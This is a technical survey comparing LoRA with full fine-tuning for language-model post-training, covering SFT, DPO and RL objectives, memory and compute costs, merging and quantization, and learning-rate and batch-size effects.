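# LoRA and full fine-tuning in post-training: memory, stability, capacity and safety behaviour

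## Post-training and the two ways to update a model

Full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) are two ways of updating a language model after its main training. Full fine-tuning can change all of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. LoRA leaves those weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, often one or two per cent of the model's size, according to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026). Developers use both methods for the same tasks, such as teaching a model to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous ones.

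A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Pretraining fits those predictions to a body of text that, for the leading models, runs to tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a research article from the AI company Thinking Machines. The result is a base model, which does little more than continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that is asked for the capital of France and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Post-training is everything done after pretraining to turn the base model into a usable assistant.

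*WildTrace* (2026) describes modern post-training recipes as typically combining supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open recipe that Lambert describes, used about a million demonstrations, then about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on roughly ten thousand prompts. Newer recipes often add a stage in which several specialist models teach a single final one. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods by whether the answers a model trains on come from outside (off-policy learning) or have just been generated by the model itself (on-policy learning).

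### Three kinds of training signal

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate given answers token by token. For a prompt x and a demonstration answer y, the loss is the sum of −log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) over the answer's tokens, where π is the probability that the model assigns to each token. Pretraining uses the same loss, but the data in SFT consists of prompts with good answers. In many setups, developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns only to produce the answer.

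In policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the model samples its own answers to a prompt instead of copying given ones, and a scorer rates each answer. The scorer may be a second model fitted to human preferences or a program that checks a mathematical result. Training then makes answers that scored above a baseline more likely and those below it less likely. Each step follows the average of A·∇log π(y|x), where the advantage A is roughly the reward minus the baseline. The two common forms differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. PPO (proximal policy optimization) gets it from an additional copy of the model trained to predict the reward. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples a group of answers to the same prompt, uses their mean reward as the baseline, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If one answer out of four is right and earns 1 while the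 others earn 0, the right one gets +0.75 before that division and each wrong one gets −0.25. Both methods also clip the update, so that a single batch of samples gives no further push to a token whose probability has already moved far enough in the intended direction.

A model that chases a reward can end up with answers that score well and read badly, because the reward is only a stand-in for what people want. The usual guard is a reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood at the start of the stage. Training then maximises

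expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the KL divergence measures how far the trained model's answer probabilities π have moved from the reference model's probabilities π_ref, and β sets the price of moving. Lambert notes that many recent runs on reasoning tasks switch this penalty off, so policy-gradient training does not always need a reference model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same objective and gets rid of both the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with a known fact: the best possible model under the penalised objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), where r is the reward. Solved for the reward, this becomes r = β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Next they assume that the chance of a person preferring answer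 y⁺ to answer y⁻ is σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The two answers share a prompt, so the awkward extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from a fixed set of preference pairs:

L = −log σ( β · log[π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β · log[π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

averaged over the pairs. The reference model sets the starting line for each answer: an answer earns no credit for being likely if the original model already found it just as likely. When training begins from the reference model itself, which is the default in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of a training library, both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69.

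The smaller β is, the further the model can move from the reference model before the loss becomes small. Suppose that after some training the preferred answer is exactly as likely as before and the log-probability of the rejected answer has dropped by 5. With β = 0.1, the bracket equals 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. With β = 0.5, the bracket equals 2.5 and the loss is 0.08, so this pair has almost no further effect on the weights. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, the preferred answer can also lose probability, as long as the rejected one loses more. Hugging Face notes that in practice DPO works mostly by making rejected answers less likely.

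### Which weights move

Each of these losses yields a gradient, a direction in which to adjust every weight, but the developer chooses which weights to change. Full fine-tuning changes all of them. The result is the pretrained weights plus an update containing one value for each weight, so every new task produces a complete new model.

LoRA restricts the form of that change. Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices. Take one such matrix W with d rows and k columns, which turns a list of k numbers into a list of d numbers. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices next to it, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, so that the layer behaves as if its matrix were

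W' = W + (α/r)BA

Here r is the rank, usually far smaller than d or k, and α is a constant the developer chooses. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B expands them to the size of the output. Dividing by r keeps the size of the update from depending much on the rank, so the developer has less to retune when r changes.

A starts with random entries and B starts at zero, so BA is zero and the model initially behaves exactly like the original. If both started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for each matrix contains the other as a factor. With only B at zero, B changes at the first step and A starts changing after that. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the first step of full fine-tuning would change the layer's matrix by −ηG, where G is the gradient for W, while the first LoRA step changes it by −η(α/r)²GAᵀA. The two methods therefore differ from the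 first update, whatever the loss. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, describe the LoRA update as compressing the gradient and then decompressing it (they swap the letters A and B).

The trained B and A form an adapter. A developer can store it as a small file, remove it, or merge it by computing W' once and saving the result, after which the model runs exactly as fast as a fully fine-tuned one. Subtracting (α/r)BA from W' recovers the original W. Earlier researchers used the word "adapter" for small extra layers inserted into a network, which slow the model down because the hardware has to process them in sequence. A LoRA adapter avoids this slowdown because it can be merged into W. If adapters are left unmerged, one server can hold many of them for the same base model and answer requests to all of them in the same batch.

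For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 16.8 million numbers. LoRA at rank 16 trains 4096 × 16 numbers for each of A and B, or 131,072 in total, which is 1/128 as many. The memory saving has to be calculated separately, because training stores much more than the weights. LoRA's count grows in proportion to the rank and equals that of full fine-tuning at rank 2048. Above that rank, LoRA trains more numbers than the matrix contains, but it still cannot make every possible change to the matrix until the rank reaches 4096.

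### Rank, singular values and stable rank

The restriction is easiest to see at r = 1. Let B be the column (1, 2), let A be the row (3, 4), and leave out the scaling factor. Their product is

| | |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 |

The second row is twice the first, and at r = 1 the rows of BA are always multiples of a single row, whatever B and A are. For any input, the output of this matrix is a multiple of (1, 2). The rank of a matrix is its number of independent output directions, which here is 1. An adapter with inner dimension r has rank at most r. This limit applies to the change BA and not to W', which normally keeps the full rank of W. It also applies to each matrix separately, so a model with hundreds of adapted matrices can change in many more than r ways overall.

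Rank is a crude measure, though. If the 8 becomes a 9, the rows are no longer multiples of each other and the rank jumps to 2, even though the matrix does almost the same thing as before. Singular values show how small the change is. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it maps to perpendicular output directions, and the singular values are the factors by which it stretches them. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. The original matrix has singular values of 11.18 and 0, and the altered one has 11.91 and 0.25, so its second direction contributes very little to the output.

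Stable rank measures this. It is the squared Frobenius norm (the sum of the squares of all entries, which equals the sum of the squared singular values) divided by the square of the largest singular value. For the altered matrix, this is 142 / 141.94, or 1.0004. A matrix that stretches both directions equally, such as one with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, has a stable rank of 2. Stable rank never exceeds rank, and a rank-64 adapter may well have a stable rank of 3. It also lets us compare adapters with full fine-tuning, since the change that full fine-tuning makes to a matrix nearly always has full rank, if only because of small noise in every direction.

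### Where LoRA came from

In *LoRA* (2021), Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft wanted many specialised versions of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, without a full copy for each. Their approach drew on research into intrinsic dimension. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) had introduced a method of training only the d coordinates within a random d-dimensional slice through the space of all weights, and looking for the smallest d that still gives a satisfactory solution. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied this method to pretrained language models and found very small values, about 200 coordinates for one paraphrase-recognition task on a model with hundreds of millions of weights. This inspired Hu and colleagues to hypothesise that the change to each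 weight matrix during fine-tuning has a low "intrinsic rank".

The step from low intrinsic dimension to low rank is looser than it may look, because a single random direction in weight space, cut up into matrices, will almost always give matrices of full rank. Aghajanyan and colleagues also used a lenient threshold for success. They accepted 90 per cent of the full fine-tuning score, so where full fine-tuning reached 85 per cent accuracy, 76.5 per cent was enough. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) points out that a dimension estimated by gradient training depends on the chosen tolerance and on the optimizer, and so is not quite a property of the task. Hu and colleagues did not expect a small r to work everywhere. Their counterexample was a task in a different language from the one used in pretraining, where retraining the whole model could certainly do better.

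### When the restriction matters

Full fine-tuning can make any change to a matrix that a rank-16 adapter can. The choice between them therefore depends on when restricting the update changes the result, and whether the restriction then helps or hurts.

One reason to expect little difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning is the amount of data. Thinking Machines observe that it seems wasteful to use a terabit of weights for an update learned from a gigabit or a megabit of training data. Another reason is what Lambert calls the elicitation theory, the view that post-training mainly draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining. If that is right, the necessary change might fit into a few directions. But Lambert expects the theory to hold only for lighter recipes, now that reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of the compute behind frontier models. It is much less obvious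 that a few directions are enough when a model has to learn something new.

Where the restriction does bind, it is harmful if the adapter misses something that the training data had to teach, but helpful if it rules out changes that would have damaged abilities the model already had. Researchers disagree about how far LoRA protects against such forgetting. Rank alone does not determine how much a model forgets, because it measures the number of directions in a change and not their size. A rank-one change with a large singular value can alter almost every answer that a model gives. This distinction matters for safety training, where some people argue that behaviours such as refusal need only small updates and that developers should therefore train them separately from new capabilities. The first claim is about the shape of a weight change and the second is about how to organise training, so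 evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

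## What each method costs in memory, including the reference model

Training a model takes several times as much memory as running it. To run a model, a GPU or similar chip has to hold the weights and some working space. During training, it also holds a gradient for every trainable weight, the optimizer's running averages, and the activations (intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs). DPO and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also add a reference model.

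### An 8-billion-parameter DPO run

The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take up 16 GB when stored as 16-bit numbers, or 2 bytes each. Full fine-tuning needs another 2 bytes per weight for the gradient. Adam, the usual optimizer, sets the size of each step using running averages of the gradient and of its square, and each average takes 4 bytes per weight. A single training step is often too small to change a 16-bit number, so the software also keeps a 32-bit copy of every weight and applies the steps to that. This copy adds 4 bytes per weight, for a total of 16. The reference model isn't trained, so it needs memory only for its weights.

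In a LoRA run, only the adapter needs all 16 bytes. At rank 16 on all layers it has about 43 million weights.

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, 16-bit | 16 GB | 16 GB (frozen) |
| Gradients | 16 GB | none for the base |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 32 GB | none for the base |
| Adam's two averages | 64 GB | none for the base |
| Adapter, with its own gradients, copy and averages | – | 0.7 GB |
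| Reference model | 16 GB | 0 GB |
| Total without activations | 144 GB | 16.7 GB |

Conventions differ slightly. Hugging Face's *Model training anatomy* counts 18 bytes per weight, the total if gradients take 4 bytes each, as in DeepSpeed's *Memory Requirements*. *LoRAFusion* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses 16 bytes, which gives 1,120 GB for full fine-tuning of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. LoRA at rank 16 takes 142 GB, of which the frozen base accounts for 140 GB. The paper's formula allows 32 bytes for each adapter weight, which would add only another 0.7 GB in the 8B example.

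Developers can split the 144 GB across several accelerators, such as eight holding 18 GB each. According to Thinking Machines, full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many accelerators as sampling from the same model, while LoRA fits on a layout only slightly larger than the one for sampling.

*SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA. In its method, a model learns from its own answers, which it scores using written reflections on earlier attempts. For an 8B model, the paper gives 64 GB for full fine-tuning, 18 GB for LoRA at rank 64 and 22 GB at rank 128. For a 32B model, it gives 256, 68 and 78 GB. Both full fine-tuning figures come to exactly 8 bytes per weight, which is what an all-16-bit setup without the 32-bit copy would need, and that leaves nothing for activations. The paper also lists 52 million adapter weights at rank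 64, but an adapter on every attention and MLP layer of the 8B model should have roughly 175 million. The memory figures look more like calculated totals than peak memory in a real run. If full fine-tuning is counted at 16 bytes per weight, LoRA at rank 64 would save about 85 per cent, not the reported 72 per cent.

### Getting the reference back by switching the adapter off

The LoRA run needs no separate reference model because its base weights never change, so switching off the adapter gives the model as it was before training. For each pair of answers, the software does one forward pass with the adapter and one without. The second pass takes time but little memory, because the reference needs no backward pass and each layer's activations can be discarded once the next layer has used them.

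Full fine-tuning overwrites the original weights, so it needs a separate copy of them as the reference model. This copy raises memory use by one eighth, from 128 to 144 GB. A LoRA setup that needlessly loads a separate reference model nearly doubles its memory use, from 16.7 to 32.7 GB.

If the supervised stage before DPO also used LoRA, switching off every adapter gives back the model from before that stage, which is the wrong reference. An older version of Hugging Face's DPO documentation lists three solutions. The first is to load two complete models, which brings back the extra 16 GB. The second is to merge the supervised adapter into the base model and train a new adapter on top. The third is to load the supervised adapter twice, train one copy and freeze the other as the reference. The frozen copy takes less than 0.1 GB.

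### Merging and quantized bases

Rounding makes merging inexact, because the merged weights have to be stored in a format with limited precision. Neighbouring values in BF16, the common 16-bit format, are about 0.4 to 0.8 per cent apart, so any change smaller than half that distance rounds back to the old weight. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured this rounding loss on a 120B model with a deliberately small adapter. Only 2.6 per cent of the weights changed, and 66 per cent of the update's norm was lost. In a release of the same model that mixes 8-bit and 4-bit weights, 93 per cent was lost. An ordinary LoRA run on the same data lost most of its benchmark gain in the merge. Larger updates survive better (the share that survived rose from 7 per cent at step 5 to 34 per cent at step 100), so the usual supervised adapter may lose less than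 this small one did.

Quantization stores weights in fewer bits, which makes the rounding coarser. QLoRA, a popular variant, keeps the frozen base in 4 bits and trains a higher-precision adapter on it. *Ladder Up, Memory Down* (2025) gives a formula of half a byte per base weight plus 10 bytes per adapter weight. By that formula, the 8B run drops from 16.7 GB to about 4.4 GB before activations. Ordinary full fine-tuning cannot use a 4-bit base this way because its updates are far too small to change a 4-bit number.

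A QLoRA adapter is trained only with the rounded base, so merging it into the original 16-bit weights produces a combination that was never trained. Hugging Face estimates that this reduces performance by 1 to 2 per cent and leads to more empty responses. Its documentation recommends rounding the base first, merging the adapter into the rounded weights and saving the result in 16 bits. But anyone who then wants to run DPO on a 4-bit base has to round the merged model again, which can do much more damage. *Scale-QLoRA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports merging adapters into models whose weights were already in 4 bits. In one case, accuracy at sorting bank customers' questions fell from 93.0 to 55.6 per cent because rounding returned most weights to their previous values. The paper's method avoids this by applying the rounding during training, so that the loss already reflects the weights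 that will be stored. For a DPO run, a second frozen adapter is simpler because it requires no merge.

Memory use also depends on the hardware. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 32B base model in NVFP4, a 4-bit format from Nvidia, that expanded to about 64 GB on an H100 because the software could compute directly in that format only on newer Blackwell chips. With NF4, a different 4-bit format, LoRA matched its 16-bit counterpart on five benchmarks.

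### Full fine-tuning without a reference in memory

In DPO the pairs and the reference model are fixed, so a developer can run the reference over the whole dataset before training, store two log-probabilities per pair and then unload it. The stored values for a million pairs take up 8 MB. Hugging Face offers this option in its current trainer, but not for streamed datasets or for runs that update the reference during training.

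The stored values have to come from the same weights, in the same number format, as the model at the start of training. If a developer computes them with a 16-bit model and then trains on a 4-bit base, the log-ratios in the DPO loss do not start at zero, and some pairs have a lower loss before any training. The mismatch is visible in the first batch, where the loss is no longer 0.69 for every pair.

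Other losses need no reference model. SimPO scores each answer by its average log-probability per token and trains the model to score the preferred answer higher by a fixed margin. ORPO adds a term to the supervised loss that compares the odds of the two answers. With full fine-tuning, either loss saves 16 of the 144 GB and a forward pass per step, but it no longer measures change relative to the starting model. With LoRA, it saves only the forward pass.

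### Reinforcement learning and its extra models

The reference model's probabilities cannot be precomputed when the model being trained generates its own training answers, because each answer does not exist until the current model samples it. The KL penalty needs those probabilities, so a full fine-tuning run has to keep the reference model available or drop the penalty, as many reasoning runs do.

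PPO also needs a reward model and a value model, and it trains the value model alongside the main one. If each of the four models has 8 billion weights, full fine-tuning takes 128 GB for each of the two trained models and 16 GB for each of the two frozen ones, for a total of 288 GB. LoRA with four separate copies of the base model takes about 65 GB.

Sharing base models reduces memory much further. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that the main model starts as a copy of the reference model, and the value model as a copy of the reward model. Switching off the two adapters recovers both frozen models, so two bases are enough. To get down to one base, the researchers first trained a single model to both write text and predict rewards, then gave it one adapter for writing and another for value estimates. On a 7B model, the memory for the models fell from 53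 to 16 GB per chip. They used the freed memory for larger batches, which cut the time per sample from 18.75 to 6.47 seconds. Using one adapter for both jobs saved slightly more memory but gave clearly worse answers.

*Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) avoids the joint training by keeping the supervised model as the base and adding the other three models as adapters with small output layers. In the 8B example this takes about 17.5 GB. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) reports that LoRA reduced the number of A100 chips needed for a PPO run from eight to two.

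GRPO has no value model, and a program that checks answers can replace the reward model, so its memory count is close to DPO's. It also needs memory for sampling, which often runs in a separate engine with its own copy of the weights. Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage* describes a sleep mode that moves this copy to ordinary computer memory while the optimizer runs. A 4-bit base shrinks the copy and speeds up sampling. In *QeRL* (2025), a 32B model with a LoRA adapter sampled 58 tokens per second from a 4-bit base and 34 from a 16-bit one.

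### Many adapters on one base

The base model can also be shared after training. The rank-16 adapter from the example takes 86 MB in 16 bits, so a server can hold the base and a hundred adapters in about 25 GB. A hundred merged or fully fine-tuned models would need 1,600 GB. Serving unmerged adapters is slower, because the server has to compute each adapter's contribution separately. In one test by Li and colleagues, an unmerged adapter added 5.6 per cent to the time for reading a prompt and 24 per cent to the time for generating tokens.

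Developers can also train several adapters at once, for example to compare learning rates. *PLoRA* (2025) notes that the base model and the combined memory for all the adapters must fit on the chip. Each adapter's share includes the activations for its own batch, which usually take far more memory than the adapter itself.

### Computation per step

LoRA also saves arithmetic, though much less than memory. Thinking Machines derive the saving from one N × N matrix and one token. The forward pass multiplies the matrix by its input, which takes N² multiply-adds. In the backward pass, another N² go into passing the gradient on to earlier layers, and a third N² into the gradient for the matrix itself. LoRA skips this last item because the matrix is frozen. Its two thin matrices cost 3Nr each at rank r, so the totals are

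full fine-tuning: 3N²  LoRA: 2N² + 6Nr

With N = 4096 and rank r = 16, LoRA needs 67 per cent of the operations of full fine-tuning. The saving disappears at r = N/6, which is about rank 683 here. He et al. object that, contrary to popular belief, LoRA adds operations in training. It does add 6Nr operations, but it removes far more at ordinary ranks.

Two thirds of the compute of full fine-tuning is close to the best case for LoRA. If a DPO run computes the reference probabilities during training, both methods need an extra forward pass of N², and the ratio rises to three quarters. The attention computation between tokens involves no trainable weights and takes the same compute with either method, so long texts narrow the gap further. In reinforcement learning, inference may take most of the time. In the PPO runs with LoRA by Santacroce and colleagues, each sample took 17.2 seconds of inference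 and 1.5 seconds of weight updates.

LoRA's measured effect on training time varies. *FedQuad* (2025) reports that LoRA reduced the time per batch on RoBERTa-large, a small language model, from 1,002 to 699 milliseconds, close to the predicted cut of a third. Ko (2025), in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, found that LoRA was slower than full fine-tuning on three models of up to 1.5 billion weights. On the largest, with texts of 512 tokens, a forward and backward pass took 222 milliseconds with LoRA and 177 with full fine-tuning.

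The likely explanation, according to Zhu and colleagues, is memory traffic, which rose 2.64-fold in an adapted layer. The thin matrices need little arithmetic, but the chip still has to read and write full-width activations to use them. Compared with a plain frozen layer, speed fell by about 40 per cent in the forward pass and 36 per cent in the backward pass. If each pass takes one unit of time for a frozen layer, LoRA takes about 3.2 units in total, against 3 for full fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues' improved code, which combines several of these operations, ran 1.27 times as fast on average and would bring LoRA down to about 2.5 units.

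Using less computation per step saves less overall if training needs more steps. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) compares the methods on a 0.6B model trained to the same level. LoRA took 1.56 times as many steps as full fine-tuning at rank 8 and 1.13 times as many at rank 64, but used 95 and 85 per cent as much total computation, respectively. Each figure comes from a single run.

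### What LoRA does not save

Activations take up about as much memory with LoRA as without it. *Ladder Up, Memory Down* estimates them, in bytes, as

s·b·h·L·(34 + 5as/h) + s·b·n/h

for b texts of s tokens in a model with L layers, width h, a attention heads and n adapter weights. Take an 8B model with 32 layers, width 4096 and 32 heads, and a single DPO pair whose two texts have 2,048 tokens each. The first term comes to about 61 GB, or 18 GB if the software uses a modern attention routine that does not store the table of attention weights. The second term, which is the adapter's own part, is 0.04 GB. One pair can therefore need more memory than the frozen base and the adapter together.

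It may seem odd that a frozen layer has to store its input. Zhang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-LoRA*, trace this to the matrix A. Let x be the layer's input for one token and g the gradient at its output. Leaving out the scaling factor, the two adapter gradients are

∇B = g(Ax)ᵀ  ∇A = (Bᵀg)xᵀ

Computing the gradient for B requires only Ax, which is 16 numbers at rank 16, while the gradient for A requires all 4,096 numbers in x. An earlier variant, LoRA-FA, freezes A and stores only Ax, but this restricts the adapter to A's initial random directions and gives worse results. Zhang and colleagues keep A trainable and estimate x from Ax using a small matrix fitted to each batch. This lowered peak memory by up to about 20 per cent compared with standard LoRA. *Activation-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Sequence-Compressed Low-Rank Subspaces* (2026) reports savings of 12 to 34 per cent from compressing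 the adapter's activations along the length of the text.

Gradient checkpointing, the more common remedy, works for both methods. It stores only some of the activations and recomputes the rest during the backward pass, which adds roughly one forward pass. Hugging Face switches it on by default in all its trainers. With checkpointing, a DPO run that computes its reference probabilities during training needs four fifths as many operations with LoRA as with full fine-tuning.

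The model's output scores also use memory, since the model produces one for every vocabulary entry at every position. With a vocabulary of 151,000 tokens, the scores for the pair above take about 1.2 GB in 16 bits. Hugging Face's supervised trainer can process these scores in chunks, which typically lowers peak memory by about 30 per cent, but the option does not yet work with adapters.

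## Learning rate, batch size and training stability

The learning rate η sets how far each training step moves the weights. The model learns slowly if the rate is too low, and training becomes erratic or breaks down if it is too high. A rate that suits full fine-tuning is usually much too low for LoRA, because an adapter's weights affect the model only through the product BA.

### How a product trains

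Suppose one step changes A by ΔA and B by ΔB. For an input x, and leaving out the scaling factor, the adapter's output changes by

B·ΔA·x + ΔB·A·x + ΔB·ΔA·x

In *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) use this split to analyse how LoRA learns. B starts at zero and only B changes at the first step, so the first and third terms vanish. The remaining term is ΔB·A·x, where A acts as a fixed random filter on the input.

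A step in A has little effect on the model while B is small and much more once B has grown, so the effective step size rises even if the developer keeps η constant. Adam moves each entry by roughly η per step, regardless of gradient size. In a layer of width 4096, the usual random initialization gives the entries of A a typical size of 0.009. With η = 0.0003, an entry of B needs at least 30 steps in the same direction to get that large. Thinking Machines found that the largest singular value of B exceeded that of A by the end of their full supervised runs. Full fine-tuning has no such slow start, because a given change to W has the same effect on the layer's output at any point in training.

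### Dividing by r or by √r

The product BA is a sum of r products, each of one column of B and one row of A. The columns of B all start at zero and Adam moves them in steps of the same size, so each product contributes the same change on average. The factor 1/r cancels the number of products, so a higher rank gives a less noisy version of the same first step. Thinking Machines saw learning curves for different ranks so close together at the start that they suspected a bug was making the software ignore the rank. The curves for ranks 16 and 256 moved apart only later. Over full runs, the best learning rate changed by a factor of less than 2 between ranks 4 and 512.

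The cancellation depends on Adam. Under plain gradient descent, the first step is −η(α/r)²GAᵀA, which shrinks as 1/r because AᵀA grows only in proportion to r. Rank-stabilised LoRA removes this shrinkage by dividing α by √r instead of r.

With Adam, scaling BA by 1/√r makes the updates larger at high rank r, so the learning rate η has to be lower. Chen and colleagues find that after a few steps in a wide model, the change in the output grows as η²·f·r·n, where f is the factor in front of BA and n is the layer's width. To keep that change the same size, η has to scale as 1/√(f·r·n).

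| Factor in front of BA | Best rate as rank grows | From rank 16 to rank 256 |
|---|---|---|
| α/r | constant | unchanged |
| α/√r | falls as r^(−1/4) | halved |
| constant | falls as r^(−1/2) | divided by 4 |

Measurements fit the last row fairly well. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports learning-rate sweeps with a constant factor of 2. The best Adam learning rate on a mathematics dataset fell from 0.001 at rank 2 to 0.00007 at rank 512, a factor of 14, where the formula gives 16. On a code dataset it fell by a factor of 10 over the same ranks. The highest rate tested in both sweeps was 0.001, so the optimum at rank 2 may have been higher.

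Thinking Machines show that choosing the scaling factor partly means choosing learning rates. LoRA has four relevant settings: α, the starting size of A, and separate learning rates for A and B. With Adam, doubling α and halving the rate for B leaves training unchanged, and a similar adjustment works for A, so only two combinations of these settings affect training. The first is α times the starting size of A times the rate for B, which sets the size of the first updates. The second is the starting size of A divided by its rate, which is roughly the number of steps it takes to change A substantially. If a developer raises α at high rank and lowers both rates to compensate, the first updates stay the same but A changes more slowly.

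### Ten times the learning rate

In September 2025, Thinking Machines reported learning-rate sweeps for LoRA and full fine-tuning on 14 Llama and Qwen models, all trained on the Tulu 3 demonstrations. They fitted one formula to all the results and found that the best rate for LoRA was 9.8 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The formula allowed this ratio to vary with model width, but in the best fit it did not. The ratio was also about ten in their reinforcement learning runs.

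Thinking Machines' *SL hyperparams*, a page of the company's documentation, turns the fit into a recommendation:

η = 0.00005 · M · (2000 / width)^P

M is 10 for LoRA and 1 for full fine-tuning, and P is 0.781 for Llama models and 0.0775 for Qwen models. At width 4096, the learning rate for a Llama model is about 0.00003 with full fine-tuning and 0.0003 with LoRA. For a Qwen model of the same width, it is 0.00005 with full fine-tuning and 0.0005 with LoRA.

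For runs of under about 100 steps, the best ratio seems to be nearer 15. Thinking Machines describe the evidence as preliminary, but it fits the slow start, because B is small for a larger share of a short run, which therefore needs a higher learning rate to compensate.

Thinking Machines say that they have no adequate theory for why the best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times that for full fine-tuning. They tried to derive the ratio by treating LoRA at full rank as comparable to full fine-tuning, which gives a ratio of width/(2α), or 64 at width 4096 with their α of 32. An earlier version of their *LoRA Primer*, still online in December 2025, recommended a rate 20 to 100 times higher, depending on model size, but the newer version recommends about 10 times. Chen and colleagues predict that the best rate falls as 1/√width for LoRA and as 1/width for full fine-tuning, so the ratio should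 double between widths 2048 and 8192. The 14-model fit contradicts this. Chen and colleagues' analysis covers a single trainable layer and a simplified Adam, and it predicts how the rates scale with width but not the value of the ratio.

Low rank itself probably does not cause the ratio. Chen and colleagues also tried starting A at zero and B at random, with a constant factor of 1. The best learning rate then matched that of full fine-tuning in most of their tests, at every rank. A developer could use this setup to find a learning rate with LoRA, which needs fewer resources, and then use it for full fine-tuning. *LoRA-Muon* (2026) gets a similar match by using an optimizer designed for the product BA. On small models trained on Shakespeare's text, the best tested rate was the same as for full matrices at every rank from 2 to 32. At rank 2, however, the loss was higher, at 2.16 compared with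 1.79 for full matrices.

### Large batches

Thinking Machines compared batch sizes, the number of examples whose gradients are averaged at each training step, on 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, a reasoning dataset. At large batch sizes, LoRA had a persistently higher loss than full fine-tuning. At a batch size of 32, the gap was smaller and shrank during training. Raising LoRA's rank did not close the large-batch gap, so a shortage of trainable weights is an unlikely cause. Thinking Machines suspect that a product of two matrices is harder to optimise at large batch sizes than a single matrix. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, so the gap matters mainly to developers who want large batches for speed.

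Some of the penalty may come from the slow start. One pass through 10,000 examples takes about 312 steps at a batch size of 32 but only 39 at 256, which leaves B few updates in which to grow. A higher learning rate should help, but Thinking Machines chose the best rate for each condition and still found the penalty.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Beware of the Batch Size*, show that the smallest batch is not always best for LoRA. They trained a 7B model on mathematics problems and tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size. Batch size alone changed accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. The pattern was similar at ranks from 32 to 256, which agrees with Thinking Machines' findings, but larger batches worked better with larger datasets than with smaller ones. Their main experiments did not include full fine-tuning, so they do not show whether a poorly chosen batch size hurts LoRA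 more than full fine-tuning.

### Which method is more sensitive to the learning rate

Thinking Machines used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems and Qwen3-8B on a third. LoRA and full fine-tuning reached the same peak performance, but LoRA came close to it over a wider range of learning rates.

A study of safety classifiers found the opposite. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained models with 400 million weights on 29,095 examples to label user prompts as safe or unsafe. They ran each method with 15 random seeds, at preset learning rates of 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. On an encoder, a model that reads the whole prompt at once, full fine-tuning scored 84.63 per cent and LoRA 82.57 per cent. The score is the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe prompts.

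Next they tried six rates for each method on separate validation data, from one eighth of the preset rate to five times as much.

| Rate relative to preset | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 to 1/2 | 86.3–86.9% | 85.9–86.8% |
| 1 | 83.6% | within the same range |
| 5 | 68.0% | 83.2% |

Both methods did best at a quarter of their preset learning rates. The tenfold ratio between the presets had been right, but both were too high, and this hurt LoRA much more. In 15 new runs each at the selected rates, LoRA scored 84.45 per cent and full fine-tuning 84.07. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lay well inside the two-point equivalence margin that the researchers had set in advance. The standard deviation across LoRA runs also fell from 1.99 points to 0.65.

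The scaling factor may explain some of LoRA's fragility in this study. Alderete and colleagues used α/√r with α = 64 and r = 16, which multiplies BA by 16. Thinking Machines' setting multiplies it by 2 at the same rank. With the same η and starting A, the first updates are therefore eight times as large in Alderete and colleagues' setup. The two studies also differ in model size, task and training signal, and nobody has varied these one at a time, so neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning can yet be called more robust in general.

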